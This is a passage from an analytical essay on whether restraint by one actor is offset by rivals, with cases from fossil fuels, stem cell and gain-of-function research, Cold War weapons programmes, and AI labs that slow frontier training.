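For resold fuel, the court's reasoning is sound. If Shell stops buying diesel from an independent refinery, the refinery can sell it to another dealer. No one produces less, so the price hardly changes and drivers have no reason to use less. The displacement rate is close to 100%, as it is for the sale of a plant. If Shell instead closed an oil field and left the oil in the ground, other producers would have to extract more to replace it, and the estimates described earlier suggest that they would replace only a little over half.

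Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, claimed more broadly that a court ruling would not reduce customers' overall demand for fuel (Insurance Journal, 2026). That is reasonable if Shell cuts its resale of fuel, but not if it cuts extraction.

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that a duty without a target binds Shell too little. At the hearing on 22 May 2026, it told the judges that the law does provide a basis for a specific percentage and that people need one for their protection (Milieudefensie, 2026). In April, it had also filed a second lawsuit over Shell's plans to produce more gas and no less oil (NL Times, *New lawsuit against Shell*, 2026). Because that case concerns production, the argument about resale has much less force there.

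Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects the Advocate General, who advises the Supreme Court, to give an opinion on the first case between October 2026 and March 2027. It expects the court to rule between April and September 2027.

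## What followed when one country gave up a line of research or a weapon?

When a country gives up a line of research or a weapon, displacement means that others learn something sooner, or build more weapons, than they would have if the country had carried on. No customers switch to another supplier, so sales figures don't show either effect, and governments often hide their weapons.

### Federal money for stem cells

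In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Creating a new line, a self-renewing stock of these cells, destroyed an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from their federal projects.

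Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect of the 2001 decision by counting how many papers from inside and outside the United States cited 16 founding stem cell papers each year. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American laboratories had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the decision applied only to stem cells. If the American share of follow-up papers fell in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the decision was the likely reason.

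Compared with research elsewhere, American stem cell research was about 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to detect. The August 2001 decision can hardly explain that year's shortfall, because experiments begun after it would have had little time to be published. Furman and colleagues attribute the 2001 shortfall to the 2000 presidential election, which left scientists unsure whether they would get the federal grants they had expected.

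This shortfall doesn't measure the rate of displacement, because a gap can come from a rise elsewhere as well as a fall at home, as with the forest regions compared earlier. Apart from the American shortfall, stem cell research didn't change detectably relative to RNA interference, so there is little sign that foreign teams wrote more because Americans wrote less. With only 16 founding papers, though, the study could have missed a moderate increase.

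Much of the recovery came from inside the country. Research at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33% on average and returned almost to its expected level after 2003, while research at other American institutions fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors two years later. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped only in 2001. If the restraining actor is the United States as a whole, Harvard's donors helped it catch up by itself, but if it is the federal government, the donors were other actors who took over part of what it refused to fund.

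Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall decline. They searched for every paper in the field up to 2010 and found 1,847, with an American share of 34%, the same as in RNA interference and higher than in other stem cell research. Timing explains much of the disagreement with Furman and colleagues, who found the largest gap within the first five years after Thomson's discovery. Only 42 of the papers appeared in those five years, so the gap barely affects a count over the whole decade.

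The two studies also explain the recovery differently. Vakili and colleagues largely credit state governments, which provided $250 million in 2007 alone. Publications grew quickly in states that paid early, such as California and Massachusetts, and declined in those that never paid. But the recovery began in 2004, and Furman and colleagues point out that no state awarded research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005. State money therefore can't explain why the recovery started, though it can explain where the later growth took place.

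Displacement is easier to see in the creation of new stem cell lines, the step that destroys embryos and the one Bush's limit targeted. Vakili and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Moon and Cho that covered only this work, which accounts for less than a tenth of the field's papers. American scientists did about 6% less of it than expected from their overall record in the field, while countries with permissive rules did about 5% more, and 18% more between 2002 and 2005. People in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that the reluctance of countries like the United States gave them a real chance to matter in the field.

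An opinion article in The Scientist, *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, argued that the limit had increased stem cell research worldwide by provoking states, companies and donors to pay for it. That would be a displacement rate above 100%. The citation data don't support a rate that high, at least for the early years, when American work fell sharply and work elsewhere didn't visibly rise.

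### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments alter a pathogen's genome to give it new abilities (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, 2023). In October 2014 the US government stopped releasing funds for experiments that would make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread between mammals through the air, according to the US health department (HHS). On 19 December 2017 the National Institutes of Health announced that it would resume funding such work, as Burki reports.

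The pause stopped only 21 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted about ten of them. Even if foreign laboratories had taken up all the rest, the increase would be hard to detect in the world's virus research. Nobody seems to have looked for it with a method like that of Furman and colleagues.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The NZ Herald reported on Troy Sutton, a virologist who had just finished bird flu studies in Maryland when the pause began. He told his wife that it might be time to leave academic research. If he had left, his experiments might have ended without anyone abroad repeating them. But he stayed and opened his own laboratory in Pennsylvania in 2017, so any work he had put off could resume in the United States.

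Critics of the research often point to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which combined parts of different bat coronaviruses during the pause, partly with American money. The NIH had approved that grant before the pause began, and in 2016 it decided that the pause didn't cover the experiments. Many people dispute that decision, but if it was wrong, the NIH failed to apply its own pause, which is different from work moving to China because of the pause.

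Newer American limits could provide better evidence, but they coincide with other changes. *The American brain drain*, a page by GHTC, a group that campaigns for global health research, describes foreign countries recruiting American scientists. It links this to broad cuts in research funding as well as new restrictions on gain-of-function work, so a virologist who emigrates now may be leaving for several reasons.

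### How close the next team was

Under the earlier first-arrival calculation, one team's halt delays a discovery only until the next team makes it. The gain-of-function debate began with two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. As Akst explains in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, both teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Their papers appeared about seven weeks apart in 2012, so if only one team had stopped, the result would have come out at most about seven weeks later.

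But both groups had NIH money, so one funder could have delayed both. Counting laboratories overstates the number of independent actors when those laboratories share a funder. The scientists also paused the work together for about a year after it became controversial, so that moratorium was closer to a common rule than to one actor's restraint.

The gap was longer in stem cell research. Furman and colleagues describe a handful of laboratories working in the field in the late 1990s, in Israel, Australia, Britain and Singapore as well as Wisconsin. An Australian and Singaporean team published its own human embryonic stem cell lines in April 2000, 17 months after Thomson published his. If Thomson had stopped in 1998, the discovery might have come about 17 months later. The delay could also have been longer, since the second team could read his paper, or shorter, since a team has less reason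 to hurry once another has published first.

Such near-ties are common. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. In a survey Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, more than 60% of American scientists said someone else had published their result first at least once.

Neither figure is the chance that a second team is close behind on a given project. The list leaves out discoveries that nobody duplicated, including those that somebody would have duplicated but abandoned on reading the first paper. The survey covers whole careers. If a scientist carries out 20 projects and has a 5% chance of losing each one to a rival, the chance of losing at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A figure above 60% is therefore compatible with a rival finishing first on only one project in 20.

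Near-simultaneous discoveries are probably most common in fields that many scientists consider promising, because those scientists all start from the same recent results. If one team in such a field stops, it may delay a discovery by only weeks or months.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. A government review had concluded that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own secret programme. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the programme came to include 40 to 50 research and production sites, with factories that could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The programme violated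 the Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in April 1972.

The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. It therefore long predated Nixon's announcement, although the order of events suggests displacement on an enormous scale. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that a secret decree in August 1967, two years before the announcement, already called for preparations to match American work on chemical and biological weapons. By then the Soviet programme was producing little. Some officers saw no use for it alongside nuclear weapons, and the military command considered closing it.

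In Zilinskas's account, genetic engineering saved the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories replaced genetics for decades. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the leadership wouldn't pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, supported him. The army was eager to copy any new American technology and was preparing for a possible war with China after border clashes in 1969.

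None of this required the United States to give up anything. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision could have strengthened the view that these weapons had little military value, so it may even have helped Smirnov's opponents. If those opponents had won the argument, the displacement rate would have been negative.

American restraint could have encouraged the expansion if Soviet planners wanted a weapon that no rival had or could defend against. Zilinskas lists this advantage among the likely military arguments, but he had to infer it, partly from interviews with scientists who weren't cleared to see war plans. This motive also fits poorly with evidence that many Soviet officials thought the Americans were still making these weapons. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was continuing its offensive research. When the Soviet health minister visited a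 former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial.

The Americans had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about their weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent report that a secret offensive programme was continuing. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

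Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that the deception may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff pointed to a further increase in Soviet work in January 1973, around the time he believed the false reports were arriving. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the same history, suggests only that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception didn't affect the decision to violate the convention.

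These judgements are compatible if the false reports influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it broke the treaty. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 don't mention the deception, and the records of the original decision are still secret. If the reports did matter, the expansion was a response to an American programme that Soviet leaders wrongly believed existed. They might then have reacted less strongly if they had been able to verify the American renunciation.

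The Soviet Union probably expanded its programme largely without regard to Nixon's decision. If the United States had kept its weapons, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have had an even better argument for matching them. The displacement rate may therefore have been close to zero, however much the Soviet programme grew.

Earlier American work probably contributed more to the Soviet programme than American restraint did. Leitenberg writes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one visible in the American programme before 1969. The Soviet Union also seems to have copied American bomblets from published reports. After it stopped, the United States produced no new work for others to copy, but it still released old technical details as late as the 1970s.

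### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev invited the United States to join and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and that it couldn't verify a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

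Seismometers can detect most nuclear explosions, so this case has something the biological one lacks, a fairly complete public count of what each side did:

| Year | Soviet tests | American tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 25 | 18 |
| 1984 | 27 | 18 |
| 1985 | 10 | 17 |
| 1986 | 0 | 14 |
| 1987 | 23 | 14 |
| 1988 | 16 | 15 |

The United States conducted slightly fewer nuclear tests while the Soviet Union paused its own. The number stayed low after Soviet testing resumed, so the pause probably didn't cause the drop. The simplest explanation is that American laboratories followed their own plans, which would put the displacement rate at about zero. The number of tests is an imperfect measure, because laboratories can learn more from one test of a new design than from several routine ones.

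The Soviet Union itself didn't make up many of the skipped tests either. It resumed at roughly its earlier pace and then slowed down. The figures show no rush to test before the halt, although American officials complained that the Soviet Union had finished a series of tests just beforehand. The ten tests of 1985 all took place in the first seven months, a slower rate than in 1984.

Writers disagree about whether the halt achieved anything beyond pausing the tests. Sceptics regard it as propaganda, but the political scientist Matthew Evangelista sees it as part of a long effort by Soviet and Western scientists to end testing. In 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban. The US Congress imposed a halt on American tests in 1992, but it is hard to credit the moratorium for this, because it had ended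 five years earlier and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for a treaty. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

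Here the other side cut back too, so the displacement rate looks negative. How far below zero it was depends on what Moscow would have done anyway. After the failed coup of August 1991, both governments feared losing control of the thousands of warheads spread across the Soviet republics. Gorbachev had his own reasons to bring them back to Russia, and the Soviet collapse could explain much of the withdrawal even without Bush's initiative. But the Soviet reply came within eight days and closely matched the American steps, which suggests that Bush's initiative also mattered.

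Both explanations can be partly right. The Soviet collapse explains why Moscow wanted to move warheads out of the republics, but it less easily explains why Moscow promised to destroy many of them and take others off ships. The American announcement probably mattered more for those steps, if only because Gorbachev could tell his generals that they weren't disarming alone. Bush was also giving up weapons that had lost much of their purpose. Many of the land-based ones could reach little beyond newly reunited Germany and eastern European countries that had left the Soviet bloc.

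A precise rate cannot be calculated, because neither side agreed to inspections and nobody outside Moscow knew how many weapons the Soviet Union had. Estimates of its tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to almost 22,000. That gap is larger than many estimates of the number of warheads the United States withdrew.

### Few cases, and some of them secret

The Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, when other countries seemed to have followed Nixon in renouncing such weapons. Outsiders learned the details only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected in 1989. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. Other governments may have reacted to other acts of restraint in ways that are still secret. The lack of a visible reaction is therefore weak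 evidence against displacement when the activity is easy to hide, though it is better evidence in the case of nuclear tests, which are harder to hide.

People also remember these cases because of what came afterwards, so a list of famous cases will contain too many dramatic betrayals and successes, and too few decisions that changed nothing. Britain, for example, gave up its biological weapons before the United States did, but hardly anyone asks whether another country built more as a result. The three weapons cases here all involve the same two countries within about 20 years, so we can't use them to estimate a typical displacement rate for other weapons or rivals.

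Only the stem cell study has a comparison group, which is research on RNA interference. That comparison is valid only if RNA interference research developed as stem cell research would have without the limit. Documents and interviews can show whether anyone in Moscow mentioned the American decision to give up biological weapons, and what they said about it, but not how many laboratories the Soviet Union would have built if the United States had kept its weapons.

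## What could pass to rivals when one AI company slows its training?

Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so few rivals could take over the work of a lab that slows down. But those rivals might gain the chips, researchers, customers and investors that the lab gives up. They might also have fewer of its discoveries to learn from.

### The companies at the frontier

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. It converts their various chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

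| Lab | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These figures cover both research and serving customers, which each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Most of the labs will have far more chips by now. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and it committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, three times its 2025 budget.

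Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a central estimate of 16 million for all the AI chips then operating worldwide, so the five used a little under 40%. The rest probably ran recommendation systems, image generators and the models of smaller developers.

AI labs often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%.

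Leading AI labs are only months ahead of their rivals. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and TechTrenches reports that Amodei later said this had probably cost it much of a lead of several months. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The article suggests adding about two months, because American labs often keep their best models to themselves for a while before release. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

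With leads this short, another lab would probably reach a postponed capability within months even if nobody sped up.

### Three uses for 100 units of compute

A lab that trains less can keep its chips, lease them to a rival, or cancel an order and let the supplier sell the chips to someone else. Chips became scarcer in 2026, and by May the hourly price of renting them had risen by about 30%, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chipmakers can't quickly make more, so somebody will use nearly every chip a lab gives up, though not necessarily to train a frontier model.

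Suppose a lab takes 100 units of compute out of training. If it uses them to serve its own customers or do safety research, its rivals get no extra chips, and the displacement rate through compute is zero. But a growing lab might otherwise have rented more chips to serve those customers. If it now rents fewer, rivals can rent them instead, just as if the lab had cancelled an order.

If the lab leases the 100 units to a rival that divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2025, about 50 go into research and training, so the displacement rate is about 50%. It could reach 100% if the rival uses all of them for training. Restricting the leased chips to serving customers would do little, because the rival could move its existing customers onto them and train on the chips it already has. The calculation also assumes that the rival couldn't have rented as many chips elsewhere, which is more likely to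 be true in a shortage.

If the lab cancels an order, the chips go to the next buyers in line. Suppose the lab is OpenAI and the chips go to the world's other users in proportion to what each already has. The other four frontier labs would get about 31 of the 100 units and put about 15 into research and training. These estimates are probably too low, since frontier labs are among the keenest buyers. If they took 80 of the units, they would put about 40 into research and training.

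| What the lab does with 100 units | Units reaching rival frontier labs | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them for customers or safety work | 0 | 0% |
| Leases them to a rival | 100 | 50%, at most 100% |
| Cancels an order that the supplier resells | 31–80 | 15–40% |

Over several years, the rate after a cancelled order should fall, because chipmakers who see less demand will build less capacity.

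The rate could also rise if the labs come to dominate the chip market. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, their joint share could go from 20% to about 80% within five years. If each had 40%, either lab would hold two thirds of the compute that the other didn't. If one cancelled an order, the same proportional rule would give its competitor 67 of the 100 units, compared with the 31 that four rivals would share today. Having fewer firms can therefore increase displacement when they compete for a fixed supply of chips, although it reduced displacement in Cournot's model.

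A rate measured in chips overstates how much sooner a large rival reaches a new capability. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds a little over three months.

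If Anthropic had permanently leased roughly half of its research compute, or 300,000 H100 equivalents, to OpenAI at the end of 2025, it would reach a given capability about three months later. If OpenAI put half of the leased chips into research, its research compute would grow by about 17% and it would reach that capability about three weeks sooner. OpenAI would gain less time than Anthropic would lose because it started with more compute and would use some of the leased chips to serve customers.

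### Leases between AI companies

Frontier labs lease chips from each other. On 3 May 2026, SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). That is about $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025.

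Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, around half of what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. Anthropic began using it in May and June, so a rival can take over a large data centre within weeks. However, SpaceX moved its own training to the expanding Colossus 2 rather than slowing it, and described the contract as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports. Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to serve its customers.

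In June, SpaceX agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* sets out the terms. Google could cancel or take fewer chips if SpaceX failed to deliver by the end of September and then missed a one-month grace period. After December, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

The Anthropic contract also allows cancellation on 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has described it as a 180-day lease that either side can then cancel with that notice, which would let SpaceX reclaim the chips if it needs them to train its own model, Grok.

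Such terms affect whether a lab that slows down frees its chips for rivals. Anthropic's training delay is at least six weeks, and a six-week delay is shorter than the notice period, so giving up the SpaceX chips for it would make little sense. OpenAI reportedly rents its chips mostly on long contracts (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026), so it would also keep paying for them during a short pause. It could pass them to a rival only if its contracts let it sublet them, and companies rarely publish those terms.

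During a longer pause, who owns the chips becomes important. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which both train frontier models. If it returned chips to Google, Google could give them directly to DeepMind. The displacement rate would then be about the same as if Anthropic had leased the chips to a rival, even though it had only let a contract end. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which are more likely to offer returned chips to a range of customers.

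Few of these chips would reach Chinese labs legally, because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones. Chinese labs rent some compute abroad, but according to ChinaTalk they may soon be unable to.

### Researchers who leave

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum essay, argues that a pause could drive away the people who make models more capable. They would lose their projects, and perhaps their standing in the company, while competitors kept hiring. Because they know their lab's methods, each one who left could speed up a rival, and a lab that expects this has a reason not to pause.

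If a pause frees 150 researchers and 15 of them join rivals, the displacement rate is 10% measured in labour. The rate could be higher measured in results if those 15 know how to do something their new employers don't.

The essay suggests that labs warn staff well in advance, plan new roles for them and offer paid leave to anyone who is unhappy. One commenter adds that labs should pay people mainly in cash rather than shares, since shares in a company that stops developing its models may lose much of their value. Another objects that paid leave removes talent from the market only until newcomers learn the same skills. That would still take a good while, because few people have had the chance to experiment on large numbers of chips.

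Reassigning people may be easier than the essay suggests. UA.News reports that during the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. This comes from Amodei's own account, which would be unlikely to mention resignations. Amodei also says, in the essay Mowshowitz quotes, that many of Anthropic's staff joined for its responsible practices. If so, they may also be unusually willing to accept a pause.

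Rivals try hard to recruit. In 2025, Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and Mark Zuckerberg delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire. Neither effort followed a pause, so these examples show how mobile AI staff are but not whether a pause makes more of them leave.

A researcher can change jobs within weeks and probably become fully productive within months. Only a few companies have enough chips for frontier research, so researchers who want to continue it will go to a direct competitor instead of spreading across the economy. But a rival that is short of chips gains less from another researcher, who has to share the same machines with existing staff.

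Staff may also matter less as AI does more of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the study. If AI models continue to speed up research this way, a rival would gain relatively more from a paused lab's chips than from its people.

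### Customers and investors

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, many in the industry fear that a lab risks commercial defeat if it slows down alone. But a lab that delays a training run can keep selling its existing models, and its customers have little reason to leave until a rival releases something better.

When customers do leave, rivals take a while to turn the new revenue into extra training. Suppose a lab loses $10 billion a year in sales and rival frontier labs pick up $6 billion of it. If serving the new customers costs 40% of that, the rivals have $3.6 billion left. Spending half of this on research compute, at $2 an hour for an H100 equivalent, would rent about 100,000 H100 equivalents for the year. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

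Rivals also need chips to serve these same customers. If the $2.4 billion cost of serving them is all compute, it pays for about 140,000 H100 equivalents, more than the rivals add to research. In a shortage, rivals may have to take those chips from their own training at first, so gaining customers could slow them down before it speeds them up.

Anthropic's growth in 2026 suggests that the effect can take as little as a few months if someone has spare chips, and otherwise years. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, mostly from demand for coding and other work by AI agents, and its compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. It could expand so fast partly because SpaceX had a finished data centre to rent out. The contracts it signed in April with Amazon and Google add capacity over several years.

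With few frontier labs, a larger share of the lost customers should go to direct rivals. Open-weight models weaken this effect. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performs near the frontier at about 40% lower cost. Customers who run it on their own machines may pay Moonshot little or nothing, so the lost sale does little to fund Moonshot's next training run.

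ChinaTalk also doubts that revenue lost by American labs would necessarily go to Chinese ones. But even a small share would matter to them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so gaining 5% of the two American companies' AI revenue would raise theirs by about half. More money wouldn't remove their main difficulty, which is access to compute. Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls restrict this access, as does limited capital.

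Investors could move their money faster than customers could. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Yet its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the training delay became news. TechTrenches points out that the company was joining a set of stock indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. At most, it suggests they didn't see the six-week delay as a serious loss.

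If investors did switch to a rival, its extra money would mostly raise the price of chips while supply is fixed. The rival could outbid smaller companies for some chips, but the world's total would not grow until new factories and data centres were built.

### Knowledge that rivals copy

Rivals need much less compute to repeat a discovery than to make it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how findings pass from labs with more compute to labs with less, through gossip, employees who change jobs, and researchers who reconstruct a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something works can also help a rival. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs soon released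 similar models.

According to Mother Jones, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published report, saying it could help competitors speed up their research. This is a problem for a lab that wants outsiders to confirm it has slowed down, since the records that would convince them may also help its rivals.

Competitors can learn from a released model without knowing how its developer made it. They can send it large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this. It reported 16 million such exchanges in February 2026, and a further campaign by Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges, came to light in September. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. It has an interest in that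 conclusion because it wants the government to act against the loopholes and distillation.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese labs' smaller supply of compute should put them 13 months behind American labs, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The estimate for distillation has little direct evidence behind it and relies partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. A ChinaTalk article estimates that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, since followers can also wait for training data and exercises to become cheap. It puts Chinese labs 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones.

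Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how much followers slow down when a halted leader leaves them less to copy. In the model, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge, and needs 12 months to catch up once the leader halts. Knowledge passes more slowly as the gap narrows, so the follower must rely more on its own research. Gan took the 12 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and got the 81% by fitting the model to it, so neither number is a measurement. With the leader's compute, the same follower would catch up in 4.4 months, so a leader that halts and also leases out its chips could be caught much sooner.

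How a lab holds back affects when its followers start to miss out. If the lab finishes a model but releases it six months late, followers immediately lose six months of access to it. If it postpones the training run instead, they keep learning from its existing models and miss out only from the date the new one would have been released.

Stolen weights are the exception to this gradual process, because a thief gets the model's full capability at once. A lab can't lose the weights of a model it hasn't trained. During its delay, Anthropic also made theft harder by training sensitive models on isolated computers.

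If defences against copying keep working, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but a pause by the leader will also slow them less, since they will already depend more on their own work. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. That reduction may not last, because ChinaTalk describes resellers who give Chinese users access through foreign accounts, and coding agents still reveal every step they take on a customer's computer.

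ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese labs would slow down too is about the American labs slowing down together. If only one of them stops, Chinese labs can copy the next best. If the leader is three months ahead of another American lab that keeps going, a Chinese lab that would have learned from the leader's new models can learn from the other lab's equivalents about three months later. The leader's pause therefore delays the Chinese lab by roughly three months at most, however long the pause lasts.

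## Do models of the AI race have rivals speed up or slow down?

A rival that gains chips, staff or customers from a lab that slows down still has to decide how fast to go. In formal models of the AI race, going faster makes a lab more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely. When one lab holds back, the rivals in most of these models slow down or carry on as before. Whether they speed up depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

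### Teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) appears to contain the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, each team has some skill at building AI and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The more care the winner took, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

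Suppose no team knows its own skill or its rivals'. If skill matters no more than risk-taking, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 67% with three teams and 50% with two. When one of three teams drops out, the other two become more likely to win even if they are careful, so they have more to lose by being careless. The fall of 17 percentage points comes entirely from their extra care, because if they had stayed as careless as before, one of them would have won with the same 67% chance of disaster.

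If the teams know one another's skill, the effect of one leaving on the chance of disaster depends on which team it is. The leader takes only as much care as its margin over the second team allows. With skills of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the second team leaves, the margin grows to 0.4 and the chance falls to 60%. If the leader leaves, the margin shrinks to 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%.

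### Three labs, a prize and a shared danger

Gan published a model in November 2026 that directly addresses restraint by one lab. Each of three equal labs chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research and keeps to that share until it finishes. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that puts 50% into capability research takes the 18 months described earlier to reach AI that surpasses human scientists.

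Gan measures the danger as a hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from having a capable model in use, and part from training a stronger one. Safety research lowers both parts, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75% when all the labs go at full speed, which makes H about 1.39. Three quarters of H comes from the last three months, when the models are most capable.

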